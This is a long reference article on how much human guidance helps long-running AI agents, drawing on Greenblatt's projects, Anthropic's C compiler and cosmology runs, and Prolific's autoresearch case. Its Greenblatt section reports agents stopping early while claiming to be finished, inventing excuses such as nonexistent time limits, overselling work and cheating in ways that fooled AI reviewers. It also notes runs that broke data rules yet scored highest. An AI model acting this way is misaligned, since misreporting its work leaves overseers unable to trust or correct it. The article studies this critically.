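# Human Guidance for Long-Running AI Agents: What It Adds and How Well Agents Use It

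## What human guidance to a long agent run is, and how its value can be measured

Human guidance of a long-running AI agent is anything a person contributes to the agent's work, from written goals at the start to a remark halfway through. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps to pursue a goal someone gave it. Agents now work on software and research projects for hours or days, mostly unsupervised, with a person checking in occasionally. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends giving agents about fifteen minutes of tips a day, but adds that they "aren't amazing at incorporating advice". Whether this guidance is worthwhile depends on how often agents go wrong, how often the person notices, and what the agent then does.

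### How a long run works

A run is one continuous attempt at a project. The model only reads and writes text. A program called the scaffold sends it the goal and the history so far. The model often replies with a command, which the scaffold executes before adding the output to the history and sending everything back. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as a model "autonomously using tools in a loop". A long run may repeat that loop thousands of times.

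The history soon outgrows the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once, and recall gets worse well before the window is full. So the scaffold uses compaction: the model summarises its history, and a fresh window opens with the summary in place of the original. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction loses details that turn out to matter later. Agents also keep notes in files and delegate tasks to sub-agents, which report back in condensed form.

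A person's advice enters the run as a few more sentences of text, so the agent loses it at the next compaction unless the summary or a notes file preserves it. A sub-agent may never receive it.

Many research runs add a tighter cycle, the autoresearch loop, named after a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released. Fortune (2026) lists its parts: one file the agent may edit, one metric to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, used a slower version for about ten weeks of neural-network design. On each pass their agent

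1. reads the research log and proposes a single change, with reasons;
2. edits the code and writes down what it is about to test;
3. submits the experiment and stops until the result arrives;
4. records the score, keeps the change if the score beat the previous best, and otherwise reverts it.

The last step makes the loop a hill-climber, so it discards an idea that makes the result slightly worse now but would improve it three changes later. Such loops tend to reach a plateau, where further attempts no longer improve the result. The agent also seems to become less able to judge what to try next. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) found that a model's ability to predict which change would help weakened substantially late in the loop. The agent may not ask for help, either. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which used a loop of this kind, instructed its agent not to pause to ask the human whether to continue.

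### Why some tasks need less watching

A task is easily verified if the agent can check the result quickly and automatically. Replacing an existing program with a faster one is an example, since the agent can run both and compare the outputs. The agent writes tests, fixes whatever fails, and repeats. A bad decision shows up as a failing test and seldom ruins the project.

Speeding up the full-scale training of a large model is different because every check is an expensive experiment. A Redwood Research essay divides tasks into three groups: those the agent can check as it works, those only its developers can readily check (during training or evaluation), and those that are hard for anyone to check. It places the big drop in performance between the first and second groups. It treats the need for new ideas as a separate difficulty, because a test can show that a design is poor without providing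 a better one.

Tests have limits even where they are easy to run. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Position* that when an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests stop being independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they capture what the user wanted. A clear numerical score can also mislead. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, and those ten included the seven with the highest scores.

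### Kinds of human input

People contribute to a run in ways that differ a good deal in what they cost and what they could possibly achieve:

- A specification sets goals, rules and measures before the run starts. The author of the Redwood essay spent one to two hours writing one for very large software projects, and reused much of it.
- Restarts and repairs get a stuck run moving. Safdar and Saadeldin had to amend their instructions so that the agent would stop polling the computing cluster and simply end its turn.
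- Approvals let a plan through or hold it back. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, had a reviewer pass or return an agent's plan before any training began.
- General nudges ask the agent to take stock, keep going or mind the clock, without saying what is wrong.
- Concrete advice names something to do differently, for instance a switch to another training method.
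- New constraints and permissions change the rules midway. Safdar and Saadeldin gave their agent access to the research literature, and later demanded a "bold structural hypothesis" from it.

Any guidance given after the specification is an intervention, but only some interventions are advice. A general nudge hardly needs a person. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes a scaffold that can tell the agent how much time has elapsed at 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the run, and send a reminder whenever processor use falls below half. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent receives a fixed message after each non-final submission, with an invitation to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach.

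Real messages mix these kinds. The reviewer who returned a plan to Lim and colleagues' agent also told it to spend most of its budget on another method, combining a refusal with advice. When Safdar and Saadeldin demanded bolder hypotheses, they listed five example directions, and the agent then tried adaptations of all five. They acknowledge that the list shaped the direction of the research.

### Why counting interventions is not enough

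Comparing the number of interventions in a log with the run's result is an unreliable way to measure the value of guidance. People step in when a run is going badly, so troubled runs collect more interventions and may still end up worse than others. Counting also gives every entry equal weight, but thirty-eight of forty entries may be approvals and restarts, and a single sentence can redirect a week of work.

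A more basic problem is that a log records only what happened. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) define the value of an intervention as the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it, from the same point in the same run. To observe both outcomes, they replayed agents to a chosen moment in a simulated household and tried each option from there. Knowing that an agent was in trouble did little to show whether help was worth sending. Among the moments with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over to an expert was the best choice in 46 per cent, and giving up was best in 48 per cent because in those cases the expert could not rescue the attempt either.

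Interventions can also do damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, attached a second model, a critic, that predicted failures well and then either warned the agent or undid its last step. If *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils, then the change in the success rate is

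*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In a pilot on household tasks that one agent failed 89 per cent of the time, *r* was about 0.12 and *d* about 0.56. These values predict a gain of about 4.5 percentage points; the best gain on the full set of tasks was 2.8. On question-answering tasks, where agents mostly succeeded unaided, the same interventions had more successful runs to disrupt, and one model's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points. The same arithmetic applies to guidance from a knowledgeable person with a specific suggestion, but the figures don't, because these interventions were only warnings and retries from a machine.

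### What a fair comparison needs

The natural way to measure the value of advice is to fork the run at one point and continue one branch with the advice and the other without it, keeping the agent, task and remaining budget the same. One benchmark-building run described later in this reference used this design. Lim and colleagues added a third branch.

The researchers gave their agents ten hours to train a small language model for a test. Left alone, the agents mostly kept training it on worked examples. For each of three tests, the researchers went back to the middle of a finished run and told the agent either to reconsider its strategy or to switch to a named alternative. The alternative was based on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards the correct ones.

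| Continuation from the same point | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own course | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider, no alternative named | 48.0%, on a subset | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch to a named alternative | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

In the middle row, every agent told only to reconsider stuck with training on examples, so the gain seems to have come from the content of the instruction rather than from the interruption alone.

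These results call for caution because each cell is a single run, and the researchers chose the moment and the alternative after seeing how the original run ended, which no supervisor can do at hour four. The runs they forked also look weak compared with three other unguided runs of the same set-up, which averaged 77.3 per cent on GSM8K and 62.8 per cent on HumanEval. The advice brought one poor run up to the average and left the other below it. That is useful if a supervisor can recognise a poor run, but it doesn't show that advice improves a typical one.

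The successful instruction also came from a person rather than a script, though the model would receive the same text either way. A person may add knowledge of what to write and when. Testing that requires one branch that receives a fixed message on a timer, and another in which a second model reads the logs and writes the advice. Lim and colleagues' set-up did include an evaluator model, which recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of the 14 review cycles of a HumanEval run, but the agent never launched it. The agent did launch it in a different branch, where the researchers ordered it to. This comparison can't show whether the authority, the wording or the timing of the instruction made the difference. Using models to play the human in such experiments also requires care, since Wang and colleagues note that simulated users behave too much alike and cooperate too readily.

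Chance also affects an agent's results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, examined 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that agents given identical instructions diverge early, often within the first few per cent of their text. On a 500-task benchmark, the scores of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Newer models also vary, some far more than others. Over three repeats in *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that build web applications, the standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8.

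A single project is noisier than an average over many tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times on the flight task. When they compared pairings on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. They use a standard rule for how many runs each side of a comparison needs:

16 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ difference to detect)².

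Detecting the differences observed between agents required roughly 39 to 113 runs per group. Advice that shifts the result by one standard deviation needs about 16 runs per group, and a shift of two needs about 4. A small study can therefore detect a large effect but not a modest improvement. Forking a run helps by removing the differences that arose before the branch point, though chance still affects each branch afterward.

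A fair budget should also include the person's reading time, and the unguided side might reasonably get another attempt in place of guidance. On the flight task, keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts improved the median outcome by 0.0081 on the task's accuracy scale, nearly as much as the 0.0091 gain from switching to a larger model.

### A simple model of a check-in

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has the same shape as Vasudev and colleagues' formula but counts hours of agent work. The expected hours saved by one check-in are

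The expected value of human guidance, in hours saved, is: (chance that the agent is on a wrong path) × (chance that the person notices) × (chance that the agent follows the advice) × (hours that would otherwise be lost) − (chance that the agent follows bad advice) × (hours that advice wastes).

Uptake is the degree to which advice changes what the agent does next, and for how long; here it is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent is on a wrong path with probability 0.4, the person notices half the time, uptake is 0.5, and the mistake would waste 10 hours. The expected saving is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.0 hour. Suppose there is also a 0.1 chance that the person gives bad advice and the agent follows it, wasting 4.5 hours. The expected loss is 0.45 hours, so the check-in saves a net 0.55 hours on average.

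With everything else fixed, the gain drops to zero when uptake falls to 0.225. But an agent that ignores good advice may also ignore bad advice, so the last column below reduces the risk from bad advice in proportion to uptake.

| Uptake of good advice | Net hours saved, risk from bad advice fixed | Net hours saved, risk falls with uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
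| 0.225 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0 | −0.45 | 0.00 |

In the last column, the check-in never does harm, but at an uptake of 0.1 it saves under seven minutes of agent time, probably less than the person spent reading the logs. An hour of a person's time is not worth the same as an hour of an agent's, and their relative value depends on the project. The agent time at stake also depends on how often the person checks in. Daily check-ins can save the agent from a week on the wrong path, but hourly ones mostly catch mistakes that the agent would have fixed unaided.

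A single figure for uptake also hides differences between kinds of advice. In the three runs that Lim and colleagues examined, the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions for adjusting its current approach and none of the 21 for switching to a different one. If agents treat people's advice the same way, uptake would be close to 1 for advice with an hour at stake and close to 0 for advice with ten hours at stake.

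## Large software projects and the case for fifteen minutes of advice a day

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, suggested giving agents fifteen minutes of tips a day. He had already run several large projects with very little supervision. His agents were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, then recent Anthropic models, in a scaffold he wrote that mostly divided a task into pieces and handed them out.

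Two of the projects were easily verified software tasks that Greenblatt thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work, which is between about 1 per cent and a third of the whole job, depending on how the ranges pair up. In one project, the agents had beaten a large closed-source program in some respects, or come close, but they fell short of it in others and left bugs and missing features. In the other, he expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The code quality was low. Greenblatt doesn't name either task, so nobody else can check his estimates.

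His specification, which took him one to two hours, covered what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on. During the runs he reminded the agents which metrics mattered most, nudged them to keep going when they treated the work as finished, and told them to clean up their code from time to time, an instruction already in the specification. These reminders contained no new ideas about the software, so his experience with these two projects is little evidence of what a really informative tip would do.

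### What Greenblatt claims about advice

He makes three claims, in consecutive sentences:

- He expects "pretty large returns" if a person spends 15 minutes giving the agent tips every so often, for example once per calendar day.
- Agents often make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who doesn't have much knowledge of the project's current state, for example because the agent has lost sight of the bigger picture.
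- From what he has seen, agents aren't especially good at incorporating advice.

The first is an expectation. The second and third are observations, but he gives no counts for either. He didn't run the same project with and without daily tips, and none of the titles listed under his account on the forum LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt, up to September 2026 are about measuring how much tips help.

The expectation is at least consistent with the other two claims. An agent can work around the clock, so a mistake that goes unnoticed until the next daily check may waste up to 24 hours. In the invented example from the previous section, a check-in with 10 hours at stake and an uptake of 0.5 saved 1.0 hour, before subtracting the time lost to bad advice. With 24 hours at stake, an uptake of only 0.2 saves about the same. Daily tips could therefore be worthwhile even if agents ignore most of them, provided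 the person notices the mistakes.

Nine days later, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt wrote that on large tasks his agents often stopped early and reported that they had finished. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the agent would often make excuses, such as a time limit that didn't exist. It responded much better when a human user hinted that something should be done. If he asked directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Finishing a skipped item is easier for an agent than changing its priorities, so this doesn't necessarily contradict his remark about poor use of advice.

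The same essay gives a reason to doubt that fifteen minutes is enough to notice what has gone wrong. A person with so little time will probably read the agent's summary, and Greenblatt found that these summaries oversold the work. Some convinced AI reviewers he had told to look for the exact type of cheating that had occurred. Runs in which the agent cheated could look better than runs without cheating while achieving less. A supervisor might therefore learn more by using the program, even for five minutes, than by spending all fifteen reading about it.

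Greenblatt estimated about a 70 per cent chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, and he was more confident of this for premature stopping than for overselling. If agents no longer quit early, they will need fewer of the reminders he gave.

### How tests make up for poor judgment

Greenblatt's agents often made poor choices about what to work on next, but the projects kept advancing. He credits the cycle of testing and fixing, which let the agents recover.

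This only works if a failed test shows what needs fixing, the program can be improved in small steps, and the tests take few resources to run and are fairly easy to write. The tests can be wrong, but an agent can improve them as it goes, or several agents can write separate sets. Greenblatt thinks that software with many interacting parts running at once is harder to build this way, because someone has to work out the overall structure in advance.

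Weak judgment does more harm when such checks are missing, because a misjudgment that would waste part of a day with good tests can instead end up in the conclusions. Greenblatt also tried to automate small AI safety research projects, where his biggest obstacle was that agents made somewhat bad choices or considered a result good when it wasn't. He often compensated by making them do the project far more thoroughly, which led to a lot of low-value work.

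A commenter on the Redwood Research essay questioned whether the software results showed any ability to manage long projects. The commenter argued that a giant team of people who each knew little about the project could do much the same, because each could pick a failing test, look up the right behaviour in the program being copied, and fix the code. The commenter proposed asking how long each member of such a team would need to stay on the job. Greenblatt accepted that the answer for his tasks might be only a few days, but he thought agents with that ability could still have large effects.

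The reader expected such a team to make a huge number of mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and write code that is hard to maintain. This fits Greenblatt's remark about agents losing sight of the bigger picture. A person who checks in once a day could take responsibility for the whole project, which nobody on the team does.

Another comment suggests that the value of a daily tip varies a great deal from day to day. Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time on easily verified tasks that take people years or decades and need few new ideas, but would reach 90 per cent reliability only on tasks of hours or days. If a long task were simply a chain of steps with the same small risk of failure at each, these two lengths would differ by a factor of only

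ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6.

The forecast gap is far larger. The commenter attributed it to some tasks containing a "trap", a part that needs taste or a new idea and that the agent fails at. Greenblatt agreed that some of the tasks have a part that agents find hard. If this is right, tips help little on most days but a great deal on the day the agent reaches a trap, provided the person recognises it.

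### A research task that ran short of ideas

Greenblatt also gave his agents an AI research task, which was to improve something people had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in somewhere between a few days and a bit over a week. They were poor at finding ideas, choosing which ones to investigate and deciding how much effort each deserved. They spent most of their time on small tweaks and a good deal of it waiting for experiments to finish.

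This task was also easy to verify, so a lack of tests can't explain the difference. A person with a good idea could plausibly have contributed much more here than in the software projects, but they would have to be an expert, not just anyone with fifteen minutes to spare.

Greenblatt still held roughly this view in August 2026, when he said in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview (*Ryan Greenblatt*) that agents lacked "taste about in-the-weeds experiments", although their taste was improving. He said they could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that being mediocre isn't that helpful.

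In a study by Anthropic, however, human ideas didn't improve agents' results. The agents developed methods to reduce unwanted behaviours in AI models, such as deception, and some received human ideas as an initial direction. Anthropic suggests that such agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers". But these were well-characterised problems with benchmarks, and ordinary methods probably had more room to work than they would on a target that people had already optimised. The agents also received the ideas at the start, and a suggestion may be more useful once an agent has run out of things to try.

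### The C compiler: advice in the form of tests

Two projects at Anthropic give more concrete examples of what people do when agents run for a long time. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can execute. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma's *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026) describes a project in which an agent wrote a new version of a program used in cosmology. Both projects used Opus 4.6, and each had an established program to compare its results with.

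| | C compiler | Cosmology program |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and time | 16 in parallel; nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks | One, able to start sub-agents; a few days, with several restarts |
| Human input before the run | Goal, parts of the design, test suites, build scripts, a loop that starts new sessions | Goal, accuracy target, a plan worked out with Claude, rules for testing and note-taking |
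| Human input during the run | New tests for observed mistakes, automatic checks on code changes, a way to divide the hardest task | Occasional check-ins, some by phone |
| Established program | GCC | CLASS |
| Result | 100,000 lines of code that can build the Linux kernel for three processor families | Differences from CLASS of under 1 per cent across its various outputs |

The compiler cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access, and nobody directed them hour by hour. According to the only human-written paragraph in the documentation of *Claude's C Compiler*, Anthropic's public code for the project, a person wrote tests for Claude to pass but never debugged with it or gave it feedback on code quality.

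Carlini was more involved in the run than that suggests. He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and he kept changing them as he saw what went wrong. Near the end, for instance, the agents began to break existing features whenever they added new ones, so he set up a system that tested each change and enforced the rules more strictly.

His most important intervention came when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent had picked a different failing test or a different small program to compile. The kernel was a single task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler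 had handled. If it didn't, the agent could hand more files back to GCC until it had narrowed down the fault. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

A supervisor could have told the agents in one sentence that they were all fixing the same bug and should use GCC to split up the files. Building that advice into a test has a big advantage, because agents don't have to remember it or agree with it. Every new session started without memory of the earlier ones and ran into the same test. This is the most favorable case for replacing advice with tests, but someone still had to work out what was wrong, and writing such a test presumably takes an expert much longer than fifteen minutes.

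Tests also weren't enough for the agents to solve every problem. To start on x86 processors, Linux needs some 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so they used GCC for that part instead. Carlini tried hard to remove this and other limitations but didn't fully succeed.

People disagree about how much human work the compiler replaced. Greenblatt estimated roughly a year for one person, while a commenter on the Redwood Research essay accepted more than a month but not a year. The compiler passed 99 per cent of most test suites, but the compiler researcher John Regehr lists bugs that make it produce wrong programs. One bug could lose the sign when converting a 32-bit number to a 64-bit one, turning −1 into 4,294,967,295. Simon Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler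 system, was generally impressed by the code. Lattner concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates implementation.

Code written for everyday work can also pass its tests and still be poor. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, had software maintainers review agents' solutions to a standard set of programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected many solutions that passed the automatic tests. METR says the agents might do better with "more elicitation or human feedback", so it doesn't take this result as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

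### Steering only where the tests stop

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, objected that the compiler project used too little steering. In his experience, "a few hits here and there" completely change the quality of an agent's work. He tried a smaller project, an emulator for the Z80, an old processor. He wrote a specification, had an agent collect technical documentation, and supplied demanding test programs. A fresh agent then worked for 20 to 30 minutes without any prompts, and its emulator passed the tests.

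Sanfilippo then moved on to the ZX Spectrum, a home computer built around that processor. The agent had a basic version running after ten minutes. It then got the timing wrong when simulating how the machine loads programs from cassette tape, a part of the project where it couldn't easily run the emulator and watch the screen. He told it to reorganise the code so that the tape and the processor could advance together, one step at a time, and loading worked a few minutes later.

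This is what we would expect if tests replace advice. The agent got no steering where it could check its own work, and got a specific design suggestion where it couldn't. It also acted on the suggestion immediately, which is a better response to advice than Greenblatt describes. But the project was small, a very experienced programmer was watching, and there was no second run in which the agent had to solve the tape problem alone. Sanfilippo says a comparison run without documentation would make the experiment more compelling.

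### A solver for cosmology

Mishra-Sharma's program predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. It had to match all the features of CLASS and also be differentiable, meaning it can calculate how its outputs change with each input, which makes fitting the theory to data much faster. He set an accuracy target of 0.1 per cent because that is about how closely the two standard programs agree. Splitting the work among many agents would have been difficult because a small error in one stage of the calculation affects every later stage.

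Mishra-Sharma recommends spending most of one's time on the instructions. He revised his with Claude, and the written plan included design decisions from an initial attempt at the program. During the run he sometimes checked the agent's progress on his phone while queuing for coffee. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier version of his post, also describes a shared file where a supervisor can write new instructions. The scaffold checks the file periodically and passes the instructions on to the agent. This makes it easy to give the agent a tip, but neither version lists any tips he gave.

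The agent's program came within 1 per cent of CLASS, but this fell short of the original target, and the match wasn't acceptable in every regime. For a while the agent tested the program at only one set of cosmological parameter values, so it didn't notice errors that appeared at other values. Galletti, Volkmann and Brandstetter (2026) avoided this problem in a similar project, *gyaradax*. Agents translated more than 30,000 lines of plasma simulation code with human oversight, and the researchers compared the new program with the old one in 46 plasma configurations.

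The single test point is a good example of Greenblatt's second claim, because someone who knew almost nothing about the project could have asked whether the agent had tried other values. Other mistakes were harder for an outsider to notice. The agent confused different conventions for writing the same equations, and it spent hours on bugs that, according to Mishra-Sharma, a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. He isn't a cosmologist himself, so fifteen minutes of useful advice on those bugs would have had to come from someone else.

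## A stalled search for a training recipe, restarted by five minutes of advice

Some of the bugs in the cosmology program needed an expert's advice. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* (Petrova, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which the advice contained no expertise. An autoresearch loop had spent about eight hours looking for a better way to train a small language model, and by its own metric the result was slightly worse than no training. A researcher then asked the same AI model to review the work so far and propose something the loop hadn't tried. The next two experiments produced by far the best scores of the project.

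Prolific sells access to human participants, and AI agents can now request feedback from them, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that agents need people. But it published detailed data, and some of the figures are evidence against its headline claim.

### Fifty experiments on autopilot

The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, had to improve SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a model with 360 million parameters. It used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the kind a judge preferred. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, judged the answers.

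The agent's target was the model's accuracy on pairs held back from training. For each answer, the calculation takes

log (probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the untrained model).

A pair counts as correct if this number is higher for the answer GPT-4 preferred. Before training, the number is zero for every answer, so every pair is a tie and the model scores 0.500 by definition. A score below 0.500 means training moved the model away from GPT-4's preferences more often than towards them.

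Five of the 50 experiments failed before the agent responded. The other 45 ran for about ten minutes each. Prolific groups most of them into phases:

| Experiments | What the agent changed | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Learning rate and its schedule | 0.464 |
| 6–13 | Loss function, the formula that training minimises | 0.466 |
| 14–17 | Random noise added to the input (NEFTune) | 0.484 |
| 18–23 | Settings of the optimiser, which updates the weights | 0.508 |
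| 28–36 | Weighting of the pairs, batch shape, weight decay | 0.486 |
| 37–48 | Finer learning rates, input noise again | 0.498 |
| 49–50 | Another loss function | 0.492 |

Only experiment 18 scored above 0.5. The agent tried to get back to that result in experiment 29, but training diverged and the score was 0.454. Its final recipe scored 0.492.

The agent's notes already included LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which turned out to be part of the best recipe. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones instead. At the end of experiment 10, the agent wrote that it should move on from the loss function to "optimizer, batch shape, LoRA, or NEFTune". It later tried the other three, but not LoRA.

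### The five-minute session

The researcher opened a session in Claude Code with the same model and gave it the results and the history of code changes. The researcher asked it to review the whole run and suggest a promising recipe that the loop had missed, without mentioning LoRA or any other method.

Within minutes, the model proposed two changes. The first was to use LoRA with rank 32, where the rank sets how many weights are added. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, rank 32 means training 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The second was to train only on pairs whose answers GPT-4 had scored at least two points apart, because these give a clearer signal. The model wrote the code, started the training and monitored the logs. The score was 0.628. Without another prompt, the model doubled the rank to 64, and the score rose to 0.648.

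The researcher spent the five minutes writing the prompt and briefly checking the proposed recipes. Even the loop's highest-scoring experiment had scored 0.120 less than the first advised recipe, so chance probably doesn't explain the jump. But the model introduced LoRA and the filtered data together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### What people thought of the results

Prolific retrained a model with each recipe on the full data and asked 305 participants to compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The five models, including the untrained one, formed ten pairings. Three people judged each pairing on each of 50 prompts, for 1,507 judgements in total. The win rates below leave out ties.

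| Comparison | Wins for the model named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Default recipe against untrained model | 52.7% | 44.2–61.0 |
| Loop's final recipe against untrained model | 52.1% | 43.2–60.8 |
| LoRA rank 32 against untrained model | 66.4% | 57.6–74.2 |
| LoRA rank 64 against untrained model | 59.7% | 50.9–67.9 |
| LoRA rank 32 against loop's final recipe | 51.2% | 42.6–59.7 |
| LoRA rank 64 against loop's final recipe | 46.4% | 37.9–55.1 |

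Prolific's article emphasises the comparisons with the untrained model, where only the two advised recipes won clearly. Its technical report, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, compares the advised recipes directly with the loop's final recipe, which the agent had found alone. These direct comparisons are the better test of what the advice added, and people had no clear preference in them. Although the rank-64 recipe had the highest score of all, people chose it slightly less often than the loop's final recipe.

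Pooling all the comparisons gives a similar picture. Prolific fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each recipe a strength *s* and predicts that recipe *i* beats recipe *j* with probability

*s*ᵢ ÷ (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

The strengths were 1.173 for the LoRA rank-32 recipe, 1.043 for the loop's final recipe and 0.809 for the untrained model. The rank-32 recipe should therefore beat the loop's recipe about 53 per cent of the time and the untrained model about 59 per cent.

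Prolific's explanation is that the metric rewards agreement with GPT-4, which tends to prefer long and heavily structured answers. The advised models sometimes rambled. Given a prompt for a haiku about autumn, the rank-64 model wrote verse after verse, and all three judges preferred the loop's three-line answer. The advice clearly restarted the search, but we can't assume that the model improved as much as its score did.

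### How the loop rewarded luck

The loop decided whether to keep a change after a single run and never repeated a run to check. *ScienceClaw* (2026) works out how often this kind of rule accepts a useless change. Suppose a loop tests each change on two problems. A change with no real effect still improves the result on each problem with probability *p*, by luck, and worsens it with the same probability. If the loop keeps any change that improves more results than it worsens, it keeps this one with probability

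2*p* − 3*p*².

For *p* = 0.1 this probability is 0.17, so a loop that tries 40 useless changes will keep about seven. Requiring an improvement on both problems reduces the probability to *p*², or 0.01, but the loop then rejects more good changes. A change that improves each result half the time and worsens it a tenth of the time would pass 25 per cent of the time under the strict rule and 65 per cent under the loose one.

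The scores in Prolific's loop were close enough for luck to matter. If the held-out set had 1,000 pairs, for example, an accuracy near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.016, about the same as the difference between the loop's peak and final scores. After the peak, the agent kept changes that scored slightly better than the previous step, and the recipe's accuracy drifted back below 0.5. Requiring each change to beat the best score so far wouldn't have worked either, because no later experiment reached the peak of 0.508 and the loop would have rejected them all.

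Other developers have automated checks for random variation. *AutoScientists* (2026) measures how much the score varies between runs of the same code, immediately accepts gains of more than two standard deviations, and repeats smaller ones with a new random seed. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) retests the best result on new seeds after the loop stops. Such checks might have stopped the agent from chasing experiment 18, but they wouldn't have prompted it to try LoRA.

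### The person, the fresh start or the question

Prolific acknowledges that this was one run on one task and that it didn't test other versions of the prompt. The advised session also got two experiments on top of the original 50, but nobody gave the loop two more without advice as a control. It would probably have produced another small variation.

The researcher's expertise seems to have mattered little. Prolific says that anyone experienced in running agents could have written the prompt, and it recommends scripting something similar as a periodic check-in. The timing didn't take much judgment either, since the session came after the last planned experiment. The researcher looked over the proposed recipes before the training, which a script wouldn't do, but Prolific doesn't say that this check changed anything.

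Prolific's loop made a separate model call for each experiment, in which the agent read the results so far and proposed a change. The agent had therefore already started afresh 45 times, which could help if an agent gets stuck in its own earlier reasoning. The Claude Code session was also a fresh start, but it let the model study the whole history before proposing anything and combine two new ideas before facing another keep-or-discard decision.

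That leaves the question itself, which I think is the most plausible of the three explanations.

In the loop, the agent always had to find the next change to the current recipe. The researcher instead asked what was missing from all 50 experiments, a question that another small adjustment couldn't answer. But generic prompts don't always work. When Lim and colleagues told their agents to reconsider without naming an alternative, every agent stuck with its method, and a general nudge in a research run described later produced nothing. Prolific's prompt may have worked because it explicitly asked for something new, or because the agent happened to have a good untried idea.

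Forking the run at experiment 50 could separate these explanations. One branch would continue the loop, a second would open a new session with the loop's usual instructions, a third would receive the question from a script, and a fourth would receive the advice from a researcher. With two experiments per branch and five repeats, this would take 40 experiments, fewer than the original run. A later section describes a benchmark-building run that researchers did fork at a plateau.

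### Plateaus with other causes

Other loops besides Prolific's have stalled, and a request for new ideas wouldn't have fixed all of them. In Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project, the agent's results plateaued for 29 experiments. Six brought small gains, averaging 0.17 percentage points, and the last twelve all failed. Progress resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to the literature, explicitly allowed it to change the code, and required it to cite a source for each idea or label the idea as its own extrapolation. The share of experiments that changed the code rather than just the settings rose from 5 to 76 per cent, and accuracy on the image test rose from 95.10 to 96.59 per cent. The researchers introduced these changes together, so they can't say which one mattered.

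The same agent later had a lapse similar to the forgotten LoRA note. During another plateau, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on its current design. Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the keep-or-discard rule, which favours small changes that improve results quickly. They attribute some of the behaviour to the agent, which went back to safe ideas for several turns after a bold one failed, even when the instructions allowed another attempt.

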